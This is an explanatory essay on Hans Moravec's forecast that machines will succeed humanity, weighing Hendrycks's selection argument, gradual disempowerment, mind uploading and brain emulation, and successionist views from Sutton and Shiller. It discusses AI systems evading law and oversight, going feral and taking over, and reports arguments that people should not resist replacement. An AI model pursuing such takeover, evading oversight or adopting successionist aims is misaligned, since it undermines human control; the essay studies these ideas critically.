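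Culture also still depends on people, which limits what it can become. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) points out that ideas have always needed people to carry them, so a belief or custom that badly damaged its community tended to disappear when that community failed. This limit never gave much protection, and it would vanish if machines could create, choose and pass on ideas among themselves.

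Language models offer an early example of machines passing on culture. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes produced a moody, defensive character that called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Models from other companies now behave similarly after a few lines of prompting. The pattern survives partly because machines reproduce it easily, but so far people still do most of the selecting. They spread it because they found it interesting, and AI companies now usually adjust their products to prevent it.

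### How people would live

Moravec (1993), in *The Age of Robots*, described what would happen to people along the way, in three stages.

The first was to begin in the early 2000s, as robots took over farming and manufacturing. Most people would then earn their living by entertaining or serving one another. Moravec saw a problem with this because robots don't buy things. Today's service workers get their money from customers who work in industry. If industry employs nobody, money flows into it and doesn't come back. In the extreme case, warehouses fill with goods that nobody can afford.

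Shareholders would still receive dividends, so without reform a few owners would live like feudal lords while everyone else competed to serve them. Moravec expected voters to reject this. In the early 1980s James Albus, who ran the automation division of the US National Bureau of Standards, suggested giving every citizen stock in trusts that owned the automated industries. Moravec thought social security could also distribute the income. Governments would tax the robot companies, pay out the money as pensions, and gradually lower the retirement age towards birth.

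In the second stage, by about 2050, fully automated companies would compete for human customers. People would live rather like the citizens of Kuwait or Saudi Arabia, where oil money pays for foreign labour. They would scatter from the big cities into small communities, which Moravec called tribes, and each tribe would live on taxes from robot companies. A tribe that taxed too heavily would drive the companies away.

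People would keep control mainly by keeping the vote to themselves. They would also write the law, including human rights and antitrust rules, into the companies' software so that no company would want to cheat. If one went wrong anyway, the built-in rules would make every other company act against it. Anyone who wanted to turn themselves into a robot would have to give up their legal standing as a human and leave Earth, with a severance payment.

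In the third stage of Moravec's prediction, after 2100, machines would complete their takeover in space. Companies would set up research divisions on asteroids to avoid high taxes on dangerous facilities on Earth. When a parent company failed, its division would carry on without customers, taxes or voters to update its laws. Moravec called these orphaned divisions and the transformed humans "Exes". They would redesign themselves as they liked, trade, merge and sometimes eat one another, and Darwinian selection would determine which designs lasted. He thought people who stayed on Earth too long before joining them might routinely be used as raw material.

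In Moravec's own scenario, people govern superhuman machines for decades with taxes, votes and law. If those methods work in 2050, he needs a reason for them to fail later, and his main one is that some machines get out of reach. That isn't obviously inevitable, since a government able to write human rights law into every company's software could presumably also forbid unsupervised factories on asteroids. Moravec would answer that companies need those factories to keep up with their competitors, but in his scenario voters set the terms of that competition.

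In a 1995 *Wired* interview, Charles Platt told Moravec that the system of built-in laws and police clauses seemed fundamentally unstable. "It is unstable," Moravec agreed, and he said that creating the machines and their laws would be the most important thing humanity ever did. In *Robot*, he expected "tame" machines to support people only for a while and thought the future belonged to the "wild" ones.

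### The first readers

John McCarthy, who had disputed Moravec's case for faster computers, refereed *Mind Children* for Harvard University Press. In his letter, *Review of Moravec's Mind Children* (1986), he recommended publication, mainly because the book had so many ideas that would interest readers. He expected that most readers, like him, would find some of the ideas convincing and others not. He complained that many of Moravec's ideas for building "nanocomputers" and the like involved wishful thinking, and that this "isn't sufficiently acknowledged".

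That complaint was about hardware, and the letter contains no objection to the prediction that machines will replace people. McCarthy's notes for the letter end with the words "hierarchy, inevitability" next to a page number, which may mean he had doubts about how inevitable this was. He didn't explain the note or mention it to the publisher, so this review doesn't show whether he agreed with the prediction.

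M. Mitchell Waldrop, a reporter for *Science*, addressed the prediction in a review published in the *New York Times* on 1 January 1989, which Picciano reprints in *Hans Moravec's Book*. Waldrop admired the chapters on robotics and found the long-term vision important, but he had two complaints that bear on whether the prediction will come true. He thought Moravec presumed that advanced robots would be conscious, and asked how they could otherwise be our heirs. He also noticed that Moravec never expressed "the slightest doubt that what can be done will be done".

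Waldrop's complaint about consciousness matters less here than he suggests. It is fair to ask whether unconscious machines would deserve to be called heirs, but they could still run the factories and write the books. Moravec defended his prediction by arguing that economic competition would force nations to develop robots as fast as possible. Waldrop also complained that Moravec had barely mentioned war, although armies had always been among the main sponsors of computer and robotics research. This was a gap in the argument, but filling it would have helped Moravec, because a country that may accept slower growth to keep people in charge is much less likely to accept a weaker army than its neighbour's.

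### Selection as a danger

Several later writers share Moravec's view of competition and think it will end badly for people. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety makes an evolutionary argument for this in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. AI systems seem to meet all three, because companies build many different ones, base new versions on old ones, and copy whatever sells.

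He expects people to hand over control gradually. A company checks the advertisements its AI writes, and after a year without a mistake it stops checking. Then it asks for a whole campaign, and gives the system a bank account and the power to hire and fire. Companies and countries that refuse to hand over control lose out to competitors that do. An AI system told not to get caught breaking the law also has more options than one told not to break it, and will tend to do better.

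Hendrycks appeals to the Price equation, a general formula for how a trait spreads. If copies inherit the trait unchanged, it reduces to

change in average trait = covariance of trait and fitness ÷ average fitness,

where fitness is the number of copies each individual leaves. The covariance is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more copies.

Suppose two AI systems start out equally common, and one of them breaks the law when it can get away with it. If breaking the law increases its copies by 10 per cent every round while the other stays level, it will be 117 times as common as the other after 50 rounds. If fines and wary customers instead reduce its copies by 10 per cent every round, the other will be about 190 times as common. A small advantage is decisive over many generations, and AI generations can be very short. But fitness is an input to the equation, and Moravec,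 Hendrycks and their critics disagree about who will determine it.

Hendrycks uses web browsers as an example of evolution outside biology. Internet Explorer lost to Chrome despite Microsoft's efforts to protect it, because it became slow and unreliable and people stopped using it. Selection in this case favoured what users wanted.

His use of "selfish" also makes the conclusion sound better supported than it is. He calls a machine selfish if it spreads at people's expense, whether or not it intends to, and replacing a worker can count. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on his paper, applies the word to AIs that help people build more intelligent AIs that are harder to interpret. If the word covers this much, competition probably does favour selfish machines, because employers and customers will pay for them. But this falls far short of Hendrycks's conclusion,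 which is about machines with no motivation to cooperate with humans.

An economist writing on the blog Marginal Revolution made a related complaint in 2023. The economist wanted a model instead of a string of verbal arguments, since evolutionary biology and economics are both full of models, and couldn't see why Hendrycks jumped to such extreme conclusions without one.

### Losing influence without a takeover

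Kulveit and colleagues assume much less about the machines. They argue that people could lose control of their civilisation even if no AI seeks power and each one does what its users ask. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well today partly because they can't run without human participation. In the United States, about 60 per cent of GDP pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. If machines do the work, people lose most of that leverage, even though they keep their votes and preferences.

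The authors distinguish two outcomes that Moravec tends to treat as one. In relative disempowerment, people remain comfortable or even get richer, while their share of economic decisions shrinks towards zero. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer afford necessities such as land and energy, because machines make more profitable use of them. Moravec's growing space settlements are an argument for relative disempowerment. Absolute disempowerment also requires that the remaining people can't protect their property or income.

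Moravec's pensions were supposed to provide that protection, but Kulveit and colleagues explain why they might not. A government funded by its citizens' taxes has to care whether they are productive and willing to pay. If it taxed machines instead and handed out the money, people's economic needs would be met, but they would depend entirely on the state, which would no longer need their support.

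Both sides use the oil states as evidence. Moravec pointed to free education and health care, which spread across the population within a generation. Kulveit and colleagues cite research on "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and can be less responsive to their citizens as a result. Both descriptions can be accurate, but together they weaken the case for Moravec's second stage, which relies on voters to keep the machines in check. Voters don't choose the government in Kuwait, Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates, so the oil states are better evidence for the comfortable retirement than for human control.

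The comparison is loose, however, because the Gulf monarchies had no established democracy to lose when the oil money arrived. A country that already has courts, parties and elections might keep them for much longer. Nobody knows, because no democracy has ever been able to do without its citizens' work.

### Whether people could direct the competition

Law already affects how attractive it is to replace a worker. Employing a person brings minimum wages, safety standards, social security contributions and income tax, while AI systems bring few equivalent costs. Kulveit and colleagues list this among the pressures towards automation, but legislatures set part of the price difference and could change it. However, companies move to wherever taxes are lower, as Moravec foresaw for his tribes. Rules strong enough to decide the outcome would probably need agreement between countries, and Hendrycks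 accepts that unprecedented coordination could prevent the competition and thwart natural selection.

Ownership is another means of control. People can still own a company after machines have replaced its entire staff, but ownership gives them control only if they can understand what the company is doing and overrule it. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that they could, because AI labour may be too fast, too large in scale and too complex to oversee. Moravec seems to have expected something similar. The Futurist's *Robots* (1999) describes the corporations in *Robot* as "owned only nominally by people".

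Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks scenarios like Kulveit's leave out too much of how societies behave. In these scenarios, every feedback makes things worse, and society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. Jedlička draws on the historian Alex Roland, who wrote that technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. People who expect machines to replace them may decide differently, just as depositors who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and change what happens to the bank. Strikes, bans or political movements could then interrupt automation well before machines could run things alone.

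Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people wouldn't notice and coordinate, and they answer that companies profiting from AI will use their money to influence politics and public opinion. This is a reason to expect opponents to struggle, but it doesn't show that they will lose. Jedlička's argument counts more against Moravec's claim of inevitability than against his prediction. Conflict makes the future harder to predict, and it might speed automation up, for instance if a government facing strikes decided to replace the strikers.

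The philosophers Simon Friederich and Maarten Boudry deny that competition must favour selfish machines. In *The Selfish Machine*, their reply to Hendrycks, they compare the development of AI to domestication. People who can plan ahead do the selecting, and they may choose docility and obedience, as breeders do with animals. The more intelligent agents direct the process, the less it resembles evolution in the wild, even in a fiercely competitive market.

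This is a good reply to anyone who thinks variation and copying are enough to produce ruthless machines, but people can select only for what they can observe. Hendrycks points out that a product that only appears useful may sell as well as one that is useful, and a breeder whose dogs could tell when they were being watched would have a harder job. Domestication also doesn't rule out Moravec's conclusion. Docile machines could end up doing all the work of maintaining culture because their owners wanted them to.

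The same limit applies to the argument that machines needn't acquire aims of their own. Human Progress makes this argument in reply to the "gorilla problem", the worry that people could end up at the mercy of more intelligent machines, as gorillas are at ours. Natural selection gave humans and gorillas drives to survive and compete, but intelligence alone doesn't supply goals, so a very clever machine might do nothing. That is a reasonable objection to stories about machines that want to dominate. It doesn't answer Kulveit and colleagues, whose argument requires only machines that do what companies and governments ask of them, or Moravec, whose second stage requires only machines that follow corporate law.

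Aims of some kind matter once machines reproduce without supervision, because those that act to preserve and copy themselves will become more common, whatever their designers intended. Friederich and Boudry accept this, and agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent AIs could gravely endanger human societies if they "go feral", reproducing on their own and competing in a truly Darwinian way. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) restates their position in response to a newer warning, which the evolutionary biologist Eörs Szathmáry and others published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Boudry writes in *What Does AI Want?* that the most general reply to his own commentary in that journal was that serious experts share an intuition that AI could do catastrophic harm, and that this calls for precaution. That intuition may well justify regulation, but it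 doesn't make catastrophe likely.

Moravec set the same condition in 1988, writing that the takeover would be complete once machines could maintain, reproduce and improve themselves without help, and he took for granted that people would let them.

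## Transferring human minds to machines

Moravec thought people could become machines themselves rather than stay behind while machines took over. In the 1989 article he adapted from *Mind Children*, he wrote that a long life would lose much of its point if people spent it listening to far cleverer machines explain their discoveries in baby talk. He didn't expect genetic engineering to help enough, since an improved brain would still consist of neurons, which switch less than a thousand times a second. Moving a brain into a robot body would leave the brain as limited as before, so he looked for a way to move the mind out of the brain.

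### The robot surgeon

In Moravec's thought experiment, the patient lies awake with an open skull, next to a computer that is powerful enough to match a brain but has no program to run. A robot surgeon places a hand on the brain's surface. Instruments in the hand map the chemistry of the tissue in three dimensions and detect the pulses passing between its neurons. The surgeon uses these measurements and a thorough knowledge of brain structure to write a program that imitates the top layer of tissue. The program receives the same inputs as the tissue, and the surgeon adjusts it until their outputs almost match.

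Next, while the patient holds down a button, electrodes in the surgeon's hand override the tissue and send the program's outputs to the rest of the brain. If the patient notices no difference, the surgeon makes the connection permanent and removes the tissue, which no longer affects anything. The hand sinks a fraction of a millimetre and starts on the next layer. Eventually the skull is empty. The surgeon lifts out the hand, the old body dies, and after a moment of silence and darkness the patient wakes up in a new mechanical body.

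In *Dualism Through Reductionism*, Moravec (1986) presented an earlier version as a real and desirable possibility. It replaces the brain in clumps of about 100 neurons. A brain of 100 billion neurons has a billion such clumps, so replacing one per second would take more than 30 years.

Moravec concludes that the mind still works at the end, because the patient never lost consciousness or even a train of thought, and that it is still the same person. The first conclusion could be true without the second, since the computer might contain a conscious person who wrongly remembers having been the patient.

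The computer beside the patient may need to be more powerful than Moravec's 1989 figure of 10^13 instructions a second, which is too low to simulate a brain's individual cells. If the surgeon has to simulate them to match this particular patient's tissue, the operation needs about 100,000 times as much computing power, by Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate for spiking neurons. Moravec assumed in 1989 that computing became a thousand times cheaper every twenty years. At that rate, the need for extra computing power would delay the operation by about 33 years without ruling it out.

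### Whether a program could imitate the tissue

The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose objected to the idea in *Matter Over Mind* (1990), his review of *Mind Children* for The New York Review of Books. He found the operation horrific, but his main complaint was that Moravec didn't separate established science from speculation. In particular, Moravec never told readers that he was relying on a disputed view called strong AI. It holds that the brain works like a computer, and that any sufficiently elaborate computation gives rise to consciousness, whether neurons, chips or cogwheels carry it out.

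Penrose described two alternatives, the philosopher John Searle's and his own. Searle accepts that a computer could simulate a brain but denies that the simulation would be conscious. Penrose thinks conscious thought depends on physical processes that no computer can simulate. If he is right, the surgeon could never write a program that matched the tissue responsible for consciousness.

Penrose's main argument, which he summarises in a journal article about his book *The Emperor's New Mind* (Penrose 1990), comes from a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. Gödel showed that for any consistent set of axioms and rules broad enough to cover arithmetic, it is possible to construct a statement that the rules can neither prove nor disprove. Yet a mathematician who understands what the symbols mean can see that the statement is true. Any program for generating mathematical truths corresponds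 to such a set of rules, so there is always a truth that the mathematician can see but the program can't generate. Penrose concludes that mathematical insight isn't computation, and that the brain must use physics that computers can't reproduce.

But the mathematician can see that the statement is true only by knowing that the rules are consistent. If mathematicians' brains run some very complicated program, nobody knows what its rules are or whether they are consistent, so nobody can use Gödel's method to find a true statement that the program can't prove. Penrose's argument also requires new physics, which he expects to find in the gap between the quantum behaviour of particles and the behaviour of everyday objects. He accepts that most physicists see no need for a new theory there.

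The review contains a simpler objection that doesn't depend on Gödel. Many parts of the brain have subtle functions, and a volunteer might not notice if a small part stopped working. As the surgeon removed more tissue, less of the conscious person would remain to notice what was missing, until no awareness was left. This is a good reason not to trust the button. The objection is weaker against the surgeon's other check, comparing the program's signals with the tissue's, because a program that failed to do the tissue's work should produce different signals.

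### Whether the program would be conscious

Comparing signals can't answer Searle, because he expects a simulated brain to produce the right signals without experiencing anything. In his best-known argument, the Chinese room, he imagines himself locked in a room with stories in Chinese, questions about them, and rules in English for manipulating the Chinese characters. He produces correct answers by following the rules, but he doesn't know any Chinese and doesn't understand the stories. He argues that a computer following the same rules doesn't understand them either.

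Penrose finds the argument quite persuasive for the simple story-answering programs Searle had in mind, but not conclusive for a program as complicated as a brain. He also points out that if running a program did produce awareness, the person carrying out its steps wouldn't necessarily share it. Searle's failure to understand Chinese is therefore weak evidence that nothing in the room understands it.

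But the argument does expose a gap in Moravec's test. The rest of the patient's brain receives almost the same signals whether the button is up or down, so the patient would say that nothing had changed even if some of the experience had disappeared.

The philosopher David Chalmers has the best reply to this. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, imagines replacing the parts of a brain one at a time with electronic parts that respond to every input exactly as the originals did. The person's behaviour never changes. There are three things that could happen to their consciousness:

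1. It could vanish suddenly. Then replacing some tiny part, perhaps a single neuron, would turn a fully conscious person into one with no experience at all.
2. It could fade. At some stage the person might see only in black and white while sincerely describing colours, and would be completely wrong about their own experience despite functioning normally.
3. It could remain throughout.

Chalmers thinks the first two are very hard to believe, so he concludes that consciousness depends on how a system is organised rather than what it is made of. He thinks simulating consciousness is like simulating a computer, which produces a real computer, rather than like simulating a rainstorm, which doesn't make anything wet.

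This makes Searle's position look strange but does not refute it. Chalmers admits it is logically possible that gradual replacement would turn everyone into zombies, people who behave normally but experience nothing. He adds that most people would stop worrying about this once they had friends with partly electronic brains. He is probably right, but those people could still be mistaken.

Chalmers's argument also covers less than Moravec wanted, because it applies only when each part has a working counterpart. In the 1986 version, the surgeon sometimes combines several clumps into one more efficient program. Moravec also imagined mathematical rewriting so thorough that a single event in the original program survives only as a correlation between events in distant machines. He thought the person would remain intact as long as the two programs were mathematically equivalent. Chalmers's argument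 doesn't support this, because such a program may have no part that corresponds to any neuron.

Moravec went further and asked whether a mind needs hardware at all. He suggested that if a person is a mathematical pattern, its mere existence might feel the same to that person as being run on a machine. He said he wasn't prepared to pursue this idea. Penrose raised the same possibility as a difficulty for strong AI, asking why any material is needed if the material doesn't matter. Someone who thinks a printed description of a brain is obviously not conscious has to explain what running the program adds.

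### Pattern identity and body identity

Even if the program is conscious, people might object that it is a new person and that the operation killed the old one. Moravec thinks this objection rests on a view he calls body identity, which defines a person by the material of a human body. His own view, pattern identity, defines a person as the pattern and process in the head and body, whatever machinery supports them. On this view, the person survives as long as the process continues.

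He contrasts the two views by imagining a matter transmitter. It scans a traveller, takes the body apart atom by atom, and sends the description to a receiver, which builds a duplicate from local atoms. Under body identity the machine kills the traveller, whereas under pattern identity the traveller survives and moves to a new body.

Penrose describes a further argument for the pattern view, which he thinks partly explains the appeal of strong AI. A living body continually replaces almost all of its material, and in quantum mechanics, particles of the same kind are exactly alike. If all the particles in someone's body changed places with matching ones from the bricks of their house, nothing would have happened. The arrangement of the particles distinguishes the person from the house.

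The argument defeats the view that a person must keep the same atoms, but Chalmers doubts that anyone holds that view. Philosophers who tie people to their bodies usually say that a person survives as long as the same living organism or brain does. An organism can go on living while its atoms are gradually replaced, but it doesn't survive being taken apart by a transmitter or an aspirator. The ordinary replacement of atoms therefore doesn't show that the robot surgeon's patient survives.

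In his referee's letter on *Mind Children*, John McCarthy suggested that Moravec might expand the chapter on this subject, "What Am I?", but didn't say what was missing.

### Two copies of one person

A pattern can exist in two places at once, which is a problem for the view that a person is a pattern. If the transmitter sends its signal to two receivers, two people step out. Each remembers being the traveller, and neither has a better claim to be that person.

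Moravec answers that both are the traveller. He compares a person to a sentence printed in thousands of books, which is still one message however many copies there are. As the two copies have different experiences, they gradually become different people. He argues that killing one immediately would destroy nobody, because the other could still do everything it might have done, but that killing one after a year would be murder. For the same reason, someone who died shortly after making a backup would lose very little, and Moravec dismisses any remaining fear of death as a leftover from the time when people had only one copy.

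This deals only with the moment of copying. If the traveller is the same person as each copy, the copies must be the same person as each other, but within minutes they are having different thoughts in different places. Moravec accepts that they are then two people, so he can't also say that each is strictly identical to the traveller.

Chalmers makes the problem clearer by imagining a scan that leaves Dave's brain unharmed in his body while a computer runs a copy of it. Most people would say that BioDave, who has the original body, is Dave, and that the copy, DigiDave, is somebody else. BioDave also keeps Dave's house and friends. But if DigiDave isn't Dave while the original brain exists, it is hard to see how destroying that brain could turn him into Dave.

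One possible solution is that a person continues as whichever later being is most closely connected to them. DigiDave would then be Dave only if BioDave were gone. This makes Dave's survival depend on what happens to somebody else, which Chalmers expects some people to find unacceptable.

Derek Parfit took a different approach in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). As Chalmers reports it, Parfit considered a person whose brain is divided, with each half working well in a new body. The original person can't be identical to both of the resulting people, but has a special relation to each, which we might call survival. Parfit argued that this relation, rather than identity, is what matters. By this reasoning, Dave survives as both BioDave and DigiDave, though he is strictly identical to neither.

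This seems the best version of Moravec's position. It gives him most of what he wanted, because the patient can have what matters in survival without being identical to the program. It doesn't settle practical questions, such as which Dave owns the house, and it won't persuade someone who thinks the only thing worth caring about is whether they themselves will wake up.

Penrose suggests that physics might rule out the problem of duplicate people. Nobody can copy a quantum state without destroying the information in the original. If a person's awareness depends on such a state, a transmitter could move that person but not duplicate them. Moravec's backups would also be impossible, since a backup must exist alongside the original.

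Philosophers disagree about whether a matter transmitter would kill its passengers. In a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers, which Chalmers cites, 38 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that the passenger survives, and 31 per cent towards the view that the passenger dies. Survival was the choice of 67 per cent of those who believe that identity depends on psychological continuity, compared with 12 per cent of those who believe it depends on biology. The survey didn't cover moving a mind to a computer, which replaces the biology as well as the atoms. Fewer philosophers might have thought that a person would survive that.

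### One per cent at a time

Chalmers's strongest argument that the patient survives is based on gradual replacement. Suppose surgeons replace 1 per cent of Dave's brain each month with circuits that do the same job. After 100 months none of the original is left. It is hard to believe that any single month's operation killed him. If the steps were made smaller and smaller, someone who insists that one of them did would eventually have to say that replacing a single neuron can kill a person, yet people lose neurons all the time and nobody thinks this kills them.

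Arguments of this form can fail. Removing one grain from a heap of sand always seems to leave a heap, but after enough removals there is no heap. Perhaps Dave likewise survives each month to a slightly smaller degree. Chalmers replies that the matter in our brains is also replaced over the years in ordinary life, and we don't conclude that this is gradually killing us. The comparison is fair only if circuits are as good a replacement as new living tissue, and people who think identity is biological deny that they are.

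Chalmers then imagines speeding up the process. If Dave survives a replacement that takes years, he should survive one that takes hours, then minutes, then seconds. The fastest version scans and replaces the whole brain at once. Chalmers is reasonably confident that people would survive gradual replacement, but he is much less sure about this last step, because survival may depend on the partly replaced brains in between. He says he would hesitate before agreeing to a process that destroyed his brain all at once.

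Moravec's surgical procedure falls on the safer side of that line, but transferring a mind gradually doesn't remove the problem of duplicates, because once the patient is a program, anyone with access to it can run a second copy.

Moravec expected transferred people to change. They would speed up their thinking, lengthen their attention spans and exchange memories with others, and would eventually remember mostly other people's experiences. He concluded in 1986 that in the very long run it makes no difference whether machines carry on human culture alone or together with transferred human minds, because competition would shape both into the same thing. Transfer would let people take part in the change for a while but, by his account, wouldn't preserve them.

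### Which brains have been mapped and simulated

Moravec's operation would produce a whole brain emulation. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* distinguishes this from a simulation, which only has to produce the right outputs. An emulation has to produce them through the same internal causes as the original brain. A language model trained on someone's diary, for example, is a simulation. If asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would probably make something up, while an emulation would find the memory or report that there wasn't one.

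Another of Moravec's proposals fails this test. He imagined a portable computer that would learn to imitate a person who wore it for most of their life, then take their place when they died. The computer could learn what the person said and did, but that is far too little information to determine what was in their brain.

The table combines the 2025 report's findings with details from the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* (2026).

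| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | What models reproduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | About ten complete maps | Basic behaviours in a simulated body |
| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, tracing still being checked | Some control of eye movements, and swimming in response to moving surroundings |
| Adult fruit fly | 140,000 | Female brain, and male brain with nerve cord | Activity of circuits for feeding and grooming |
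| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre of cortex, about 0.2% of the brain | Parts of the brain, including a 230,000-neuron column of visual cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | About one cubic millimetre of cortex, 0.00007% of the brain | Networks of human size with simplified neurons, run as tests of the hardware |

Even the human sample is mostly unchecked. It contains about 16,000 cells, of which researchers have fully proofread 104.

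The boldest claims concern the fruit fly. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the company Eon Systems connected a model with more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses to a virtual body, which performed several behaviours. The company's account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), more modestly describes the fly as a work in progress and a first step. Another project, *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Neural Networks Enable Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Drosophila*, used the fly's wiring as the layout of an artificial network, which made a simulated body start walking, go straight and turn.

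Walking is weak evidence of emulation, because programmers have also made virtual animals move by training networks without brain data. A better test would be whether the model responds as a real fly does when experimenters silence particular neurons or put it in an unfamiliar situation. The 2025 report finds that the field has no standard test of this kind. It scores existing models on ten aspects of realism, and none does well on all of them.

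### What emulation still lacks

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* divides the problem into scanning a particular brain and knowing the rules by which its neurons compute and change. For scanning, the cost of mapping one neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm to about $100 for recent zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, mapping one human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects a fall to about $1 per neuron by 2030, cutting the total to $86 billion. The images would fill at least two billion terabytes before compression.

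Knowing the rules is harder, because the electron microscopes that trace the wiring show little about the molecules that determine how strong a synapse is or how easily a neuron fires. Researchers have to get that information by recording from living animals, and nobody has recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once. The best recordings cover about 80 per cent of a zebrafish larva's brain and half of a worm's neurons, usually too slowly to pick out single spikes. Researchers very rarely have both recordings and a wiring map from the same animal.

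The limited success with the worm's tiny nervous system suggests that computing isn't the main obstacle. According to the 2025 report, the main barrier is experimental data, ahead of hardware and algorithms. It also says that for brains the size of a mouse's or larger, computers are limited more by memory and data transfer than by processing speed. Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes brain emulation, says that recording detailed activity in living brains remains difficult, though mapping has advanced extraordinarily. The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* (2026) proposes mapping the worm's molecules along with its wiring, to learn how the molecules produce the wiring's activity before moving on to larger brains.

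Moravec's imagined surgeon avoids all these difficulties by reading the structure, chemistry and activity of the same living tissue. Today's researchers map wiring by preserving a dead brain and cutting it into slices tens of nanometres thick. Their work therefore leads towards scanning a whole brain after death, a kind of transfer that Chalmers is unsure about. He trusts gradual transfer, but no technology exists for it.

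The Allen Institute, where one of the report's authors works, estimates that full emulations of the zebrafish larva and the fruit fly are three to eight years away, and that emulation of a human brain is a few decades away. The shorter forecast is plausible because researchers can already map these animals' brains and record much of their activity. The longer one is closer to a guess, because a human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as a fly's and nobody expects to record them all. Scientists would have to work out what most of them do from their structure and molecules, which they can't yet do reliably even for a worm.

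## Whether succession by machines would be good

Nobody can yet move a human mind into a machine, so any machines that take over civilisation in the next few decades will probably not contain the people they replace. Some writers would welcome them anyway, for three reasons that don't depend on one another. Moravec and the computer scientist Marvin Minsky regarded intelligent machines as humanity's children, whose success would also be ours. Richard Sutton, another computer scientist, thinks succession is inevitable and that people should prepare for it. The philosopher Derek Shiller and the AI market researcher Daniel Faggella argue that replacement could be right if the successors had better or more valuable lives than people do.

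### Machines as children

Moravec said the prospect of superior machines alarmed him less than it did many people. He calls such machines "ourselves in more potent form" in a passage that Jan Kulveit, the first author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, reprints in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025). Moravec expected them to inherit human culture rather than human genes.

Minsky (1994), in *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, reached a similar conclusion by thinking about medicine. Surgeons already replace some worn-out organs, and he expected them to move on to the brain, first attaching accessories through millions of microscopic electrodes and eventually replacing every part. People who accepted all these repairs would have turned themselves into machines, so he saw little sense in thinking in terms of "us" and "them". He wrote that robots would inherit the earth, "but they will be our children".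 He also wrote that we owe our minds to every creature that took part in evolution, and that our job is to make sure the work of evolution isn't wasted.

Minsky's argument applies to people who become machines, but everyone else would still face machines that had never been human. In a 2017 blog post quoted in The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, Sam Altman, now the head of OpenAI, described two possible futures. People could be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade away, or they could find a way to merge with it. A bootloader is a small program used only to start up a computer. The Nation's writer doubts that the owners of the technology would let everyone merge. In Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), Sigal Samuel reports that a biologist who supports merging, whom she met at a symposium on the subject, also expected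 only a select group to make the transition.

### Succession as inevitable

Sutton is a founder of reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error. He gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel a four-step argument in September 2025:

1. No single body speaks for humanity, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level.
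4. Over time, the most intelligent agents gain resources and power.

He concludes that control will pass to AI or to people augmented by AI. This is close to Moravec's prediction and raises the same doubt about whether people who disagree on most things could agree on limits.

Sutton also thinks people should welcome the change. In *The future of AI*, the abstract of a talk he gave in February 2026, he describes AI as the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe, which people should meet with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". A critical article, Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, quotes his view that AIs may "displace us from existence" and that we should not resist.

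Inevitability is a reason to prepare for something, but not to be proud of it. A patient with an incurable illness is wise to put their affairs in order but has no cause to celebrate. To justify pride, Sutton must also assume that the universe's next step will be good.

Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who founded the effective accelerationism movement, offers something like that premise. In a text Kulveit quotes, Verdon argues that the universe favours arrangements of matter that capture more energy and turn it into entropy, and that people should help this process along. Even if he is right about the physics, that shows only what tends to happen, not what people should do. For example, forest fires turn a great deal of energy into entropy, but that is not a reason to start more of them.

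Sutton's practical advice is more persuasive. He prefers what he calls decentralised cooperation to central control based on fear. BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear* describes such cooperation as people or machines pursuing different goals to their mutual benefit. People already live peacefully with others who don't share their aims, because both sides gain from trade and lose from fighting. Cooperation might also be safer than trying forever to control something cleverer than ourselves, but it lasts only while people have something the machines want.

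### Replacement by better lives

Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) makes the most careful case for replacing humanity. He assumes that people will be able to build artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way, including consciousness, love and creativity. He also assumes that leaving out human faults will be comparatively easy. Evolution shaped people to survive rather than to be happy, so they grow old, want things they can't have and treat one another cruelly, but designers need not copy these traits.

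He then adds the moral principle that if people can greatly improve the well-being of future generations with comparatively little sacrifice themselves, they should do so, even if this changes who will exist.

The last part of the principle addresses a well-known puzzle. Suppose a country adopts a policy of using up its resources, and life there is much worse a century later. The policy also affects who meets whom and when they have children, so different people are alive a century later than would have been under a more careful policy. They can't say the policy made them worse off, because without it they would never have existed. Most people still think the policy was wrong. Shiller argues that if it is wrong to bring about worse lives in this way, it is hard to deny that we have a similar reason to bring about better ones.

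Shiller concludes that once artificial creatures can live significantly better lives than people, and use resources more efficiently, humanity should arrange its own extinction and leave the resources to them. He rules out force and suicide. People would have fewer children, or artificial ones, and the last humans would have their artificial descendants for company. He claims that this would be "the good and decent thing for us to do as a species", but not that it is a duty.

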